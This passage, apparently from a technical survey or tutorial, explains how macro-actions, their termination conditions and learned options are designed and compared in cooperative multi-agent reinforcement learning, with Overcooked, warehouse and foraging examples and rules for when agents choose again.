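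So a macro-action should end where a teammate could take over, or where the agent's next choice depends on something it will only find out there. Amato and colleagues divided up a task with movable obstacles in much the same way. Two robots have to reach a goal square blocked by three boxes. Either robot can push a small box alone, but the large box takes both. Walking to the large box and pushing it are separate macro-actions, so the robots have a chance to coordinate before they push. Amato and colleagues left out a separate walking action for the small boxes because pushing them required no coordination.

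Each action also has to leave the agent ready for the next one. Get-Tomato ends with the tomato in the agent's hands. Go-Cut-Board puts it on the board and leaves the hands empty, which Chop requires. The agent therefore earns its first 10 points in three decisions. After chopping, it can choose Get-Tomato again, because that action also picks up chopped tomatoes.

### Ending on success and on failure

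*Policy Search for Multi-Robot Coordination under Uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2015) describes a macro-action as a robot controller that runs until it reaches its goal or detects that it has failed. In Overcooked, the conditions for failure far outnumber those for success.

| Macro-action | Ends successfully when | Ends unsuccessfully when |
|---|---|---|
| Up, Down, Left, Right, Stay | One step has passed | Does not apply |
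| Get-Lettuce, Get-Tomato, Get-Onion | The agent picks up the vegetable, chopped or not | The agent sees a teammate holding it, already has something in its hands, finds a teammate blocking the path, or finds the vegetable neither where it last saw it nor where it started |
| Get-Plate-1, Get-Plate-2 | The agent picks up the plate | The same things happen as for a vegetable |
| Go-Cut-Board-1, Go-Cut-Board-2 | The agent reaches the board and puts down what it is holding | A teammate is using the board, in which case the agent stops beside that teammate |
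| Chop | The vegetable is in pieces, after three steps | The agent is not next to a board, has something in its hands, or finds no unchopped vegetable on the board |
| Go-Counter (walled layout only) | The agent puts down or picks up an item at the central cell | Something occupies the cell, in which case the agent goes to a neighbouring one |
| Deliver | The agent puts its item on the star cell | A teammate stands in front of the star cell, in which case the agent stops beside that teammate |

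The Get, Go-Cut-Board and Deliver actions also end if the agent running them and a higher-priority agent try to enter the same cell.

Suppose an agent chooses Get-Tomato, but a teammate outside its view has already carried the tomato away. The agent walks to where it last saw the tomato and, not finding it, checks the tomato's starting position. If the tomato isn't there either, the macro-action ends. It also ends immediately if the teammate comes into view with the tomato. The team loses 1 point on a fruitless ten-step walk, a tenth of what it gets for chopping a vegetable. Without these ending conditions, the agent could spend the rest of the episode searching.

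The macro-action also ends when the path is blocked, so the agent can choose to stay put for a step, move aside or fetch something else. The designer could instead make the macro-action wait for the path to clear, but would then be assuming that waiting is always the best response.

### Why a macro-action uses only its own agent's observations

The agent can check almost every condition in the table for itself, and it detects a collision when its move fails. This matters after training, when each agent runs its macro-actions alone. If Get-Tomato ended whenever any teammate picked up the tomato, the agent would need a message from every teammate at every step.

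This mistake is easy to make in a simulator because the program stores the true position of every object. A route planner that heads for the tomato's actual cell will work in the simulator, but the agents will learn policies that depend on information they won't have when they act on their own observations. A planner that heads for the last observed position, as in Overcooked, avoids the problem.

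Local macro-actions also simplify planning. Amato and colleagues expect a macro-action to be useful when it lets the team temporarily ignore part of the problem, such as teammates' plans during a walk to a waypoint. Their framework also allows other kinds, such as a macro-action that ends when a teammate reaches a certain state or one that controls several robots, but the team would then need a way to share that information while acting.

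If agents need to communicate, the designer can add actions that change what teammates observe. In a warehouse task that Amato and colleagues used for planning, three robots retrieve boxes from two storage rooms, and moving a large box takes two robots. In one version, the robots had macro-actions for switching on a red or blue light in a storage room that robots in a waiting room could see. The designers assigned no meaning to the colours. In the resulting plan, a robot that found a large box switched on the red light. The first robot to see the light switched it off and went to help, while the third robot found no light on and went to the other room. Each macro-action still depended only on the observations of the robot executing it.

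### What the agent observes at the end

In Overcooked, the macro-observation is the agent's 5 by 5 view when its macro-action ends. This is usually enough to tell why Get-Tomato failed. If a teammate blocked the way or has the tomato, the agent sees that. If the tomato was missing, the agent is standing near its starting position with no tomato in sight. If the macro-observation were only "failed", the agent could not tell these cases apart, so it would not know whether to wait for a step, which makes sense if the path is blocked but is useless if the tomato has gone.

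The macro-observation should also show which macro-actions the agent can start next. In the warehouse planning task, a robot can pick up a box only when it sees one and drop a box only when it is holding one, so its macro-observation includes both facts. It also includes whether another robot is present, because otherwise a robot beside a large box could only guess when to lift it.

Anything more than this makes the search for a policy harder. Let $N_k$ be the number of deterministic policies that one agent has when it makes $k$ decisions in a row, with $|M|$ macro-actions and $|Z|$ possible macro-observations. To extend these policies by one decision, a planner picks a first macro-action and then one of the existing policies for each macro-observation that might follow:

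$$N_{k+1} = |M| \, N_k^{|Z|}$$

With two macro-actions and four macro-observations, an agent has 2 policies for one decision, 32 for two and about 2.1 million for three. But most macro-actions can end in only a few ways. In an example from Amato and colleagues, only two of the four macro-observations can follow the first macro-action, and three can follow the second. The number of policies falls to $2^2 + 2^3 = 12$ for two decisions and to $12^2 + 12^3 = 1{,}872$ for three, less than a thousandth of the original 2.1 million. Restricting where macro-actions may start reduces the number of policies further.

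### What a limited set can cost

A team restricted to macro-actions may miss the best policy built from primitive actions, because of the late reactions and missing end points described earlier. It loses nothing if at least one best policy is a sequence of the available macro-actions.

Amato and colleagues tested planning with a limited set of macro-actions on a small benchmark called meeting in a grid. Two agents move around a 3 by 3 grid and earn a reward only while both are in one of two goal corners. Their moves don't always take them where they should, and each agent sees its own position but never its partner. Amato and colleagues replaced the five primitive actions with two macro-actions, one for going to each goal corner. An agent stays in a corner by choosing the same macro-action again.

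They adapted memory-bounded dynamic programming, a planning algorithm that builds policies backwards from the last decision and keeps only a few candidate policies at each stage. Both versions in the comparison kept three policies per stage.

| Version | Value over 100 steps | Planning time | Value over 200 steps | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 92.1 | 3,084 s | 193.4 | 13,875 s |
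| Macro-actions | 94.4 | 133 s | 194.4 | 517 s |

Planning with macro-actions was about 23 times faster for the shorter horizon and 27 times faster for the longer one. These ratios are rough because the times for primitive actions came from an earlier publication and a different computer, but the difference in computers is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Neither algorithm guarantees the best policy, so the slightly higher values don't mean that the limited set contains better policies. Limiting the set probably did little harm here because an agent that can't see its partner learns almost nothing on its way to one corner that would make another more attractive.

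Macro-actions do not make the problem easier in the worst case. Amato and colleagues noted in 2014 that finding an optimal plan for a Dec-POMDP over a finite horizon is in the complexity class NEXP, and that the known exact methods quickly become impractical. A MacDec-POMDP whose macro-actions all last one step is just a Dec-POMDP, so it must be equally hard. Macro-actions reduce computation by leaving fewer decisions to make and fewer possible outcomes after each one.

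### Whether to keep one-step actions

Adding primitive actions is guaranteed to recover the best policy only if each agent can choose every primitive action wherever the original task allows it, and the macro-observation after each one-step action includes everything in the primitive observation.

An agent that uses only one-step actions adds an entry to its high-level record at every time step. If each entry contains the full primitive observation, this record is identical to the history that a primitive policy would use, so the agent can follow any primitive policy. If the entries omit part of the observation, two different histories can produce the same record, and the agent has to treat them alike. Suppose the macro-observation in the warehouse planning task included a robot's position but not the lights. Even with every primitive action available, the robot could not learn to go to one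 room when the light is red and to the other when it is blue.

Overcooked meets both conditions because its set includes all five primitive actions and its macro-observation is the full 5 by 5 view. Box Pushing does not meet both, because its set has no action for moving forward just one step.

The guarantee adds a lot of computation to exhaustive planning. The exhaustive planner of Amato and colleagues keeps adding decisions until every candidate policy is certain to reach the horizon. If even one one-step action is always available, some policies need a decision at every time step. This can also happen without primitive actions, because in the meeting-in-a-grid problem, an agent already in a corner chooses again at every step. This helps explain why the exhaustive planner ran out of memory beyond ten steps, even with two macro-actions.

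Extra actions are less of a burden for a learning agent, which doesn't have to enumerate policies. Xiao and colleagues typically include primitive actions so that agents can learn policies that combine them with macro-actions. In the first Overcooked layout, this raises the number of choices per agent from 9 to 14 and the number of joint choices from 729 to 2,744, but it lets an agent whose path is blocked step aside instead of starting another long walk. A sensible compromise is to keep the primitive actions that an agent needs when its macro-actions end, and to leave out the rest unless a written-out episode shows a use for them.

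### Faults that show up in training

Logging when each macro-action starts, how long it lasts and why it ends will reveal most mistakes in a hand-written set. These mistakes usually can't be identified from the average return, because several faults can produce the same low value.

Two agents can end up waiting for each other, for example when they meet head-on in a narrow passage and each runs a macro-action that pauses until the way is clear. In the log, both macro-actions would run for dozens of steps while the agents' positions stayed the same, and the episode would continue to its time limit. Ending a macro-action when a teammate blocks the path prevents this, and a priority rule helps if both agents then try to enter the same cell. Designers can also separate the places where agents wait, as Xiao and colleagues did in their warehouse tool-delivery task by giving each mobile robot its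 own waypoint beside the robot arm.

An agent may also wait for something that never happens. In the tool-delivery task, a mobile robot that chooses Get-Tool goes to its waypoint and waits until it receives a tool or 10 time steps have passed. The arm needs 6 steps to find a tool and 4 to pass it, so a robot that begins waiting when the arm starts looking for its tool can receive it right at the limit. A shorter limit would often end the wait just before the hand-over, while a much longer one would keep the robot there when no tool was coming.

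When the limit expires, the robot can choose to wait again, which is sometimes right. In *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Xiao (2022) describes a robot that had one tool and waited for the last one because delivering both together was quicker than leaving the last one to its teammate. When Xiao ran the same policy with faster robots, the robot left at once with its first tool, and its teammate, which had already returned, took the other. A fixed rule such as "always wait for two tools" would have suited only the slower robots.

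A time limit on a macro-action can't help when an agent learns to choose waiting repeatedly. The arm has a macro-action called Wait-M, which lasts one step. The team loses 1 point at every step, and another 10 if the arm tries to pass a tool to a robot that isn't there. With one decentralised Q-learning method, the arm learned to keep choosing Wait-M to avoid further penalties. A log would contain a long run of one-step waits instead of one endless macro-action. Because the end condition works correctly, the designer has to look at the rewards and the agents' exploration. Xiao and colleagues found that an actor-critic method avoided this problem, possibly because its randomised policies explore better.

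Some macro-actions continue after they stop being useful, such as when an agent keeps walking towards an item that a teammate has already taken. A large number of long macro-actions that end in failure is a sign of this problem. The designer can write down the purpose of each macro-action and have the agent check at every step whether its observations still support that purpose. For example, the Get actions in Overcooked end when the agent sees a teammate with the item. The agent cannot see teammates outside its 5 by 5 view, so some wasted walks will remain unless agents can see farther or communicate.

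End conditions can also be too sensitive. In a crowded room, a macro-action that stops whenever a teammate comes near may last little longer than a primitive action, and the average duration in the log will be close to one step. The team then has more actions to choose from but makes almost as many decisions. The controller could instead walk around teammates and end the macro-action only if no route remains, which would restore some of the benefit.

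When a skill is missing, by contrast, returns stop improving at about the same level under several learning methods, and some necessary event almost never occurs in the log. If the designer of the walled Overcooked layout had forgotten Go-Counter, the agents could still pass items across with one-step actions, but they would have to discover a precise sequence of them. If they had no one-step actions either, they might have no way to pass an item. The quickest test is to write a complete episode by hand using only the available actions and run it in the simulator. If the designer can't finish the task this way, more training is unlikely to help.

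A set can also be too large. In the walled layout, three agents with 15 macro-actions each have $15^3 = 3{,}375$ joint macro-actions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the slow progress of centralised Q-learning in Overcooked to the size of the joint set; the decentralised version still learned efficiently. If centralised learning is slow but decentralised learning is not, a designer can count how often each macro-action appears in successful episodes and remove the rare ones.

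Start conditions can reduce an agent's choices without removing any skill. When an agent is holding something, Chop and the five Get actions end without doing anything. If they are forbidden in that case, the agent has 9 choices left, and when all three agents have full hands, the number of joint choices falls from 3,375 to 729. Forbidding Deliver until the salad is complete would go too far, because it would reveal part of the recipe that the agents are supposed to learn.

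## Learning the macro-actions from experience

A designer can write macro-actions by hand only if the task divides into steps that someone can name and a controller exists for each step. In team sports, it is hard to say where "defend" ends, let alone write a rule for doing it well. A simulated robot whose joints move continuously may come with no controllers. In these cases, the agents have to learn at least some of their macro-actions.

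Agents can learn to carry out subtasks that a designer has listed. They can also learn skills and how to choose between them at the same time, from the team's reward. Or they can discover skills by exploring before anyone gives them a task.

### Learning to carry out listed subtasks

In *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025) tried to build agents that could cook with partners they had never met. The task in their Overcooked kitchens is simpler than the salad task. Two players put onions in pots and serve as many soups as they can, earning 20 points per soup. A player can move in four directions, stay still or interact with an object.

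Agents use the interact action for all picking up, putting down and serving, so the researchers listed everything it could achieve, such as taking an onion from the dispenser or putting a dish on the counter. The list had 12 subtasks, including one for "unknown".

They then trained two networks. The low-level network, the Worker, practised one subtask at a time. Each practice episode ended when the agent interacted with something or ran out of time. The reward was 1 if the agent had completed the right subtask and -1 otherwise. An extra layer in the Worker's observation marked where the subtask could end, for example at every pot that still had room. The high-level network, the Manager, learned to choose subtasks from the ordinary soup reward, with impossible subtasks blocked.

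The Manager chose a subtask at every time step because this worked better within the available training time. The subtasks are therefore not macro-actions in the strict sense, since the agent never commits to one for more than one step. The results show what an agent gains from dividing its decisions into two levels, but not what it would gain from longer actions.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compared these agents with flat agents that trained with the same partners for the same 48 hours. In one comparison, both agents trained with a model that imitated people. In the other, both trained with a population of agents of varying skill. The table gives average scores over five kitchens. In the original kitchens, the test partners were an unfamiliar trained agent, a model of a human player and an agent that acted at random. In the altered kitchens, where the researchers had swapped two tiles,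 each agent played with a copy of itself.

| Training partners | Kitchens | Flat agent | Two-level agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | Original | 102.5 | 151.6 |
| Population of agents | Original | 133.0 | 157.0 |
| Model imitating people | Altered | 10.6 | 111.9 |
| Population of agents | Altered | 8.7 | 127.3 |

The flat agents had evidently memorised their kitchens. The two-level agents kept most of their score after the tiles had moved, probably in part because the extra layer still marked the right places. They gained least in Forced Coordination, a kitchen where neither player can make soup alone, with scores rising only from 73.1 to 77.6 and from 56.7 to 58.4.

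Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also had 71 people play 80-second rounds with the agents, 47 in one comparison and 24 in the other. Teams with a two-level agent scored over 18 per cent more than teams with a flat one, and people preferred the two-level agent in 58 and 65 per cent of the pairings. The researchers suggest that flat agents learn habits that suit only their training partners, such as holding an onion until the partner stands in a particular spot. The Worker gets no reward for a partner's behaviour and the Manager doesn't control movement, so neither can easily learn such a habit.

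This approach saves the designer from writing controllers, but somebody still has to list the subtasks and build the practice environments.

### Learning skills and choices together

If nobody can list the subtasks, the agents can start with a few numbered skills that have no assigned behavior and learn a behavior for each one during training. In *Hierarchical Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Skill Discovery*, Yang, Borovikov and Zha (2019) trained agents this way in a simulated three-against-three ball game. Every ten steps, each player's high-level policy picked a skill number $z$, and the player's low-level policy then chose moves, passes and shots based on $z$.

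The team's reward trained the high-level policies. The low-level policies received a mixture for each ten-step segment $\tau$:

$$R_L = \alpha \sum_{t \in \tau} \gamma^t R_t + (1-\alpha)\, p(z \mid \tau)$$

The first term is the team's reward during the segment. The second comes from a decoder, a separate network that predicts which skill a player was using from how it moved. With four skills, the decoder gives a player about 0.25 if its skills all look alike and nearly 1 if they are easy to tell apart. Training began with $\alpha = 1$ so that players first learned to do something useful. Each time the team won more than 70 per cent of its test games, $\alpha$ fell by 0.01, to a minimum of 0.6.

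With four skills, recognisable roles emerged. One skill was used mainly to steal the ball near the home goal, and another produced the most goals. Players often chose different skills at the same time. The team learned faster than teams trained with independent Q-learning or with QMIX, a method that combines the agents' separate Q-values into a team value during training, but its final win rate was about the same. Skills that lasted 10 or 20 steps worked better than skills that lasted 5.

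In one variant, players learned their skills from the decoder alone and did worse than all the others, so making behaviour distinct was not enough to make it useful. In another, players had two hand-written subtask rewards, one for scoring and one for stealing the ball, and did better than all the others. Skill discovery may not be worth the effort where a designer can write such rewards.

Yang and colleagues also replaced some teammates with scripted players. When two of the three were scripted, the QMIX player's team saw its wins fall from 55 to 45 per cent and its losses rise from 23 to 51 per cent. The team with learned skills coped much better with the change. It drew less often, so its wins rose from 46 to 52 per cent and its losses from 39 to 45 per cent.

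All players in this method change skills at the same moment, so it avoids asynchronous execution. In *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems*, Chakravorty, Ward and colleagues (2019) let each agent learn its termination conditions along with its low-level policies. A central critic estimates the value of the options that all the agents are running. Each agent uses this estimate to improve its low-level policies and to compare the value of continuing its current option with that of the best alternative. The agents execute their options asynchronously and broadcast their observations, which the method combines into a shared belief about the team's state.

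The method outperformed its competitors in a four-room grid where agents search for goals without colliding, and it continued to perform well when the researchers added agents and goals. It also learned a task in which one agent must switch on a light so that the other can find a goal, while a single-agent version of the method never improved on that task. In a third task, each agent's switch revealed the goal in the other agent's room. PPO, a standard actor-critic method using primitive actions, did better on this task, though less steadily. Chakravorty and colleagues suspect that longer actions helped little because the agents could act simultaneously, but they did not test this. Penalizing agents for each broadcast also reduced performance considerably.

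Learning skills from the task reward alone can lead to skill collapse, in which all the skills converge on the same behaviour, or one skill takes over whole episodes. The high-level policy then has nothing to choose between. A decoder guards against this, but Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that telling skills apart is too weak a goal for a team. Many methods maximise the mutual information between the skill $Z$ and the state $S$, which can never exceed the entropy of the skills:

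$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z)$$

For four equally common skills, the limit is 2 bits, which an agent can reach by moving in four slightly different ways unrelated to its partner. Ahmad and colleagues instead run the same skill with several partners and reward it for producing situations that are similar across partners and different from those the other skills produce.

In *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026), the same researchers reward each skill for choosing actions that differ from the average of all skills in the same state. This bonus is zero when the skills have collapsed into the same behavior. They report higher Overcooked scores with both approaches than with earlier hierarchical methods. They also tested the second approach with human partners.

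### Options from the shape of the state graph

Before agents are given a task, they have no reward from which to learn which skills are useful, but they can still learn which places are hard to reach from one another. In a graph with a point for every state and a line between any two states that are one step apart, a narrow door appears as a thin link between two clusters of points. Random exploration rarely goes through the door, so a macro-action that does is likely to help with whatever task the agents are later given.

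One family of methods finds such options by giving each state $s$ a number $e(s)$ that changes as slowly as possible along the lines. These numbers form an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where the matrix $A$ records which states are neighbours and $D$ how many neighbours each state has. For an eigenvector of length 1, the eigenvalue measures how fast the numbers change:

$$\lambda = \sum_{\text{lines } (s,s')} \left( e(s) - e(s') \right)^2$$

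An eigenvector with the same number everywhere has $\lambda = 0$ and is no use. The next slowest-varying eigenvector is informative because its values differ between cells. On a row of four cells, it is about $(0.65, 0.27, -0.27, -0.65)$, falling steadily from one end to the other.

To turn this into an option, the method rewards the agent with $e(s') - e(s)$ for each step. An agent that starts at the right-hand end and walks left earns 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. It can earn nothing more once it reaches the left-hand end, so the option ends there. Reversing the signs gives a second option that leads to the right-hand end. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues rise and fall more often and produce shorter options.

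A team's state includes every agent's position, so the graph is enormous. Four agents on a 15 by 15 grid have $225^4$ joint positions, or about 2.6 billion, if they can share cells. *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which finding options for each agent alone and leaving coordination to the high-level policies fails.

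One agent switches between cells 1 and 2, while the other moves along a row of cells numbered 1 to 4. Both move at every step, so the sum of their positions stays even or stays odd, and the agents can't reach half of the joint positions from the other half. An option that takes the second agent from cell 1 to cell 4 doesn't change this, because that agent's position changes by 3 and the other's by 1, which changes the sum by an even number. An option defined for the pair can link the halves, for example by taking the agents from positions (1, 2) to (1, 1).

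Chen and colleagues call these multi-agent covering options. Building on *Learning Multi-agent Skills for Tabular Reinforcement Learning using Factor Graphs* (2022), they estimate the slowest direction in the joint graph from the agents' individual graphs. For $n$ agents with $m$ states each, this cuts the computation from the order of $m^{3n}$ to $nm^3$. With two agents and 100 states each, it falls from on the order of $10^{12}$ operations to 2 million.

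In the mazes used to test the options, agents earned a reward only if they all reached the goal area at the same time. With four agents, neither a team without options nor a team with separately found options completed the task. A team with four-agent options learned it within about 400 episodes. The method assumes that agents hardly affect one another's movements, but it still worked in a test where collisions occurred in up to 63 per cent of steps.

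The remaining weakness of covering options is that the agents don't respond to one another on the way to their targets. An option gives the team a set of target positions, which the agents reach as a group, but each agent learns on its own to walk to its target, regardless of where its teammates are.

### Measuring how far apart a team is

In *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, Steleac, Sridharan and Abel apply the slow-direction method to a different graph. They describe the team by how far apart its members are, ignoring where they are. They reason that without a task, reaching the same state is a natural basis for coordination. For example, a pass in a ball game requires two players to line up.

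They start from the state that is closest to all the agents at once, which they call the Fermat state. If $s^i$ is agent $i$'s own state and $d$ is a distance, the team's spread is the total distance to that state:

$$d_F(s^1, \ldots, s^N) = \min_{s} \sum_{i=1}^{N} d(s^i, s)$$

For three agents at positions 2, 3 and 10 in a corridor, the Fermat state is position 3 and the spread is $1 + 0 + 7 = 8$. Distance here reflects how long an agent takes to move between states, so two agents on either side of a wall count as far apart. A neural network learns these distances from recorded movement.

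Searching every state for the minimum would be too slow, so a second network predicts the Fermat state. Its training objective squares the distances, which pulls the prediction towards the agents' average position. In the corridor, that average would be position 5. The prediction therefore only approximates the state in the definition.

A single number for the spread doesn't show how the agents' states differ. Two agents that are six moves apart could be in the same row and six columns apart, or three rows and three columns apart. Steleac and colleagues therefore measure the spread separately for each feature of an agent's state. In a grid world the features are the two coordinates, and in Overcooked they also include the direction an agent faces and the item it holds.

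A network that outputs several distances could give the same answer for all of them. To prevent this, another network checks each distance for information that the distance's own feature cannot explain, such as traces of the row in the column distance. Training penalizes the distance network whenever the other network detects such information.

The joint state of four agents on a grid shrinks from eight coordinates to two. The slow directions in this much smaller graph describe ways for the team to align. In a 15 by 15 grid with three agents, the first direction lined the agents up along one axis, and its reverse lined them up along the other. The second direction brought them together on both axes. When the researchers moved two agents, the third agent's preferred positions moved too, which did not happen with covering options.

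### Voting to start a joint option

These directions produce joint options. A joint option is a single macro-action for the whole team. It contains a low-level policy for every agent, and the agents start and finish it together. A joint macro-action, by contrast, combines the agents' separate choices.

Agents vote for a joint option by choosing it, and the option starts only if all $N$ agents vote for it in the same step. Otherwise, each agent that voted for it chooses again in the next step. A primitive action needs only the vote of the agent taking it. A joint option ends when all the agents choose a special termination action or after 50 steps.

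Agents need to know enough about their teammates to vote sensibly. For example, a team might spread out to search for something and then use a joint option to gather round the agent that finds it, which works only if the others know that the agent has found it. Steleac and colleagues therefore let agents share their observations. Sharing makes execution less decentralised than in an ordinary MacDec-POMDP, although no agent sees the full state.

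Unanimous votes are rare at first. Suppose four agents each have 6 primitive actions and 20 joint options and choose independently at random. The chance that they all vote for the same joint option is

$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{26}\right)^4 \approx \tfrac{1}{23{,}000}$$

It rises to about 1 in 2,000 with only two joint options, and it is 1 in 53 for two agents with 40 joint options.

### Results in foraging and cooking tasks

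The first test domain was Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and each item of food has a level. At every step, an agent can stay put, move in one of four directions or try to load food from a neighbouring cell. As *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) sets out the rules, loading succeeds if the levels of all the agents loading that item add up to at least its level. Each of those agents then receives

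$$r^i = \frac{\text{food level} \times \text{level of agent } i}{\text{sum of all food levels} \times \text{sum of loading agents' levels}}$$

Agents can often collect low-level food alone, so the game mixes cooperation and competition. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a fully cooperative version, in which each item's level equals the sum of all the agents' levels, so collecting any item takes the whole team. With four level-1 agents and three items, each item has level 4 and gives every agent a reward of 1/12, so the team receives a total reward of 1 for collecting all three.

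Steleac and colleagues tested this version on a 15 by 15 foraging grid, with four agents and either three or five items, and in two Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. For each domain, they recorded 500,000 steps of random behaviour. They then computed 10 slow directions for foraging and 20 for Overcooked, which gave 20 and 40 joint options respectively. They trained the option policies for a million steps. The main training then lasted 20 million steps in foraging and 10 million in Overcooked, with ten runs per method.

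Independent Q-learning agents did better in all four scenarios when they had the joint options as well as primitive actions. The improvement was clearest in Overcooked, where agents with only primitive actions tended to get stuck in poor solutions. The agents with joint options also beat IPPO, the independent form of PPO, and in foraging they beat MAPPO, which adds a central critic.

The exception was VDN, which trains a team value equal to the sum of the agents' own Q-values and did better than the joint options in Forced Coordination. Good centralised training can therefore help more than joint options in a task where the agents depend on each other throughout.

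Agents with joint options also learned more slowly at the start. The researchers attribute this to letting agents start options anywhere, the problem Jong and colleagues had found in the four-room grid. The need for unanimous votes may well contribute.

These comparisons favour joint options in two ways. Steleac and colleagues chose scenarios that independent Q-learning finds difficult, so the gains would probably be smaller in easier ones. The foraging task also requires all four agents to gather round the same item, which is what options for closing the gaps between agents do well. The Overcooked results are more informative because cooking doesn't reward agents simply for being close together.

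Further comparisons separate the effect of the new representation from the effect of having joint options at all. The researchers tested the same learner with covering options, built by adapting Chen and colleagues' method, and with options built from the raw joint states. Both performed worse than options based on spread. In foraging, agents with these options could do worse than agents with none, apparently because the options drove them to the edges of the grid, away from the food. McGovern and colleagues had seen the same edge effect with a single agent.

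Measuring the spread as one number worked about as well as measuring it per feature in foraging, where agents differ only in position. The per-feature version worked better in Overcooked, where agents may need to match in one feature, such as their position along a counter, while differing in what they hold.

The team also needed few options. In the hardest foraging scenario, the first two options gave the largest gain, and six did somewhat better. In Overcooked, the first ten clearly improved performance, and gains continued up to about twenty. Larger sets added little and sometimes made training less stable. Someone using the method could start with the slowest few directions and add more only while the results improve.

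### What discovery still leaves to the designer

The method needs human judgement. In Forced Coordination, a wall separates the two cooks, so neither can reach the other's states, and the learned distances between them were unreliable. Steleac and colleagues dealt with this by leaving the vertical coordinate out of the agents' states. A designer would need to notice such a problem before training the options.

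The agents' states must also have features in common, so a drone and a robot arm with no comparable features would have nothing to align. The researchers extended the method to agents of different types and tested it on two small grids, where one agent could move along only one axis. The agents aligned on the coordinates they shared.

If every agent must vote, an option cannot involve only part of the team, such as two agents carrying a box while a third keeps searching. Chen and colleagues, however, used options for pairs of agents within larger teams. With these options, six agents learned a maze task that they could not complete with separate options or with none. Steleac and colleagues leave options for subgroups to future work.

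Finally, the discovered options all depend on what the agents did while exploring at random. If a door opens only after two agents have pressed switches together, random behaviour may never open it, and the graph will contain nothing beyond the door. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this in their continuous-control tasks by having the agents build options from some initial experience, then use those options to explore further before building more.

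## Deciding when agents choose again

A joint option starts and finishes for the whole team at once, but agents that choose their own macro-actions rarely finish together. The designer has to decide what the rest of the team does when one agent finishes. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan defined three rules for this in *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions* (2002). Under the any rule, all agents stop and choose again as soon as one finishes. Under the all rule, agents that finish early wait for the others. Under the continue rule, only the agent that finished chooses again, and the others carry on.

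### One timeline under each rule

Suppose robot A runs two-step errands while robot B starts a six-step walk. Neither can see when the other finishes, so each robot sends a message when it finishes if the rule for choosing again requires its teammate to know.

Under the any rule, both robots choose at step 0. A finishes at step 2, which stops B a third of the way along its walk, and both choose again. The same thing happens at step 4. If B picks the same walk each time, it arrives at step 6. Under the all rule, A finishes its errand at step 2 and waits four steps for B to arrive. Under the continue rule, A chooses at steps 0, 2 and 4, and B chooses only at step 0.

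| Rule | Choices before step 6 | Idle steps | Messages up to step 6 | Errands A finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Continue | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Xiao and colleagues object to synchronised decisions because agents must wait for one another and communicate reliably about when they finish. Under the all rule, if B's message gets lost, A keeps waiting. *Asynchronous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Real-Time Multi-Robot Cooperative Exploration* (2023) points out that a robot going offline doesn't block a team that acts asynchronously. The paper's robots still communicate, but each requests data from the others as soon as it finishes, without waiting for them to finish.

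Both synchronised rules get worse as the team grows. Suppose macro-actions last from 0 to 20 steps, with every duration equally likely. With $n$ agents, the shortest macro-action lasts $20/(n+1)$ steps on average and the longest lasts $20n/(n+1)$. Under the any rule, two agents get about 6.7 steps between choices, but ten agents get only 1.8. Under the all rule, two agents spend 25 per cent of their time idle, and ten agents spend 45 per cent.

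Waiting can still be useful. In Box Pushing, the all rule would make the first robot to reach the big box wait for its partner, and both could then choose Push in the same step. This would remove the main difficulty of the task by giving the robots a signal they don't otherwise have. *Hierarchical Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Abstraction* (2018) describes the same trade-off more generally: shared decision times suit communication and centralised learning, while asynchronous agents can learn more flexible policies but may find it harder to coordinate.

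### How the rules compare

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan proved an ordering for the best policy available under each rule, with a fourth case in which actions run one at a time:

$$V_{\text{one at a time}} \le V_{\text{all}} \le V_{\text{continue}} \le V_{\text{any}}$$

The any rule is best because it leaves the most choices open. A policy can continue an interrupted action by choosing it again, so the any rule can reproduce whatever the continue rule does. The continue rule can likewise reproduce the all rule if agents start no new actions until all current ones have finished.

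Choosing an action again is harmless only if the action can resume where it stopped. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2001) required each action to depend only on the current state and to affect its own separate part of that state. Macro-actions for teams often break both conditions. The Get-Tool macro-action in the warehouse has a ten-step time limit, which would restart after every interruption, and two robots pushing one box affect the same part of the state. The model also needs a central controller to start and monitor every action, according to *Concurrent Decision Making in Markov Decision Processes* (Rohanimanesh, 2006).

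The experiment had one agent doing several things at once. It walked through a grid of rooms whose doors each had two locks, and it had to hold both keys to open a door. Picking up each key took a different number of steps, and the agent sometimes dropped a key. A good plan was therefore to pick up the keys while walking, timed so that the agent held both when it reached the door. The agent lost 1 point per step and trained for 500,000 trials.

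All three rules produced faster routes than running one action at a time. The any rule did best, followed closely by the continue rule and then the all rule. The all rule needed fewer decisions per trial and settled on a policy sooner than the any rule, which Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan suspect is because it causes fewer interruptions. The continue rule also settled sooner than the any rule and ended up nearly as good, so it is the better compromise even where interruption carries no penalty.

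Lyu, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2022), in *Asynchronous, Option-Based Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, compared the rules on two multi-robot tasks. In Water Filling, a ground vehicle and a drone keep three jars topped up as the water level in each falls at random. The drone moves four times as fast as the vehicle but can only inspect the jars, so its job is to tell the vehicle which one needs water. The other task was a version of warehouse tool delivery with three robots.

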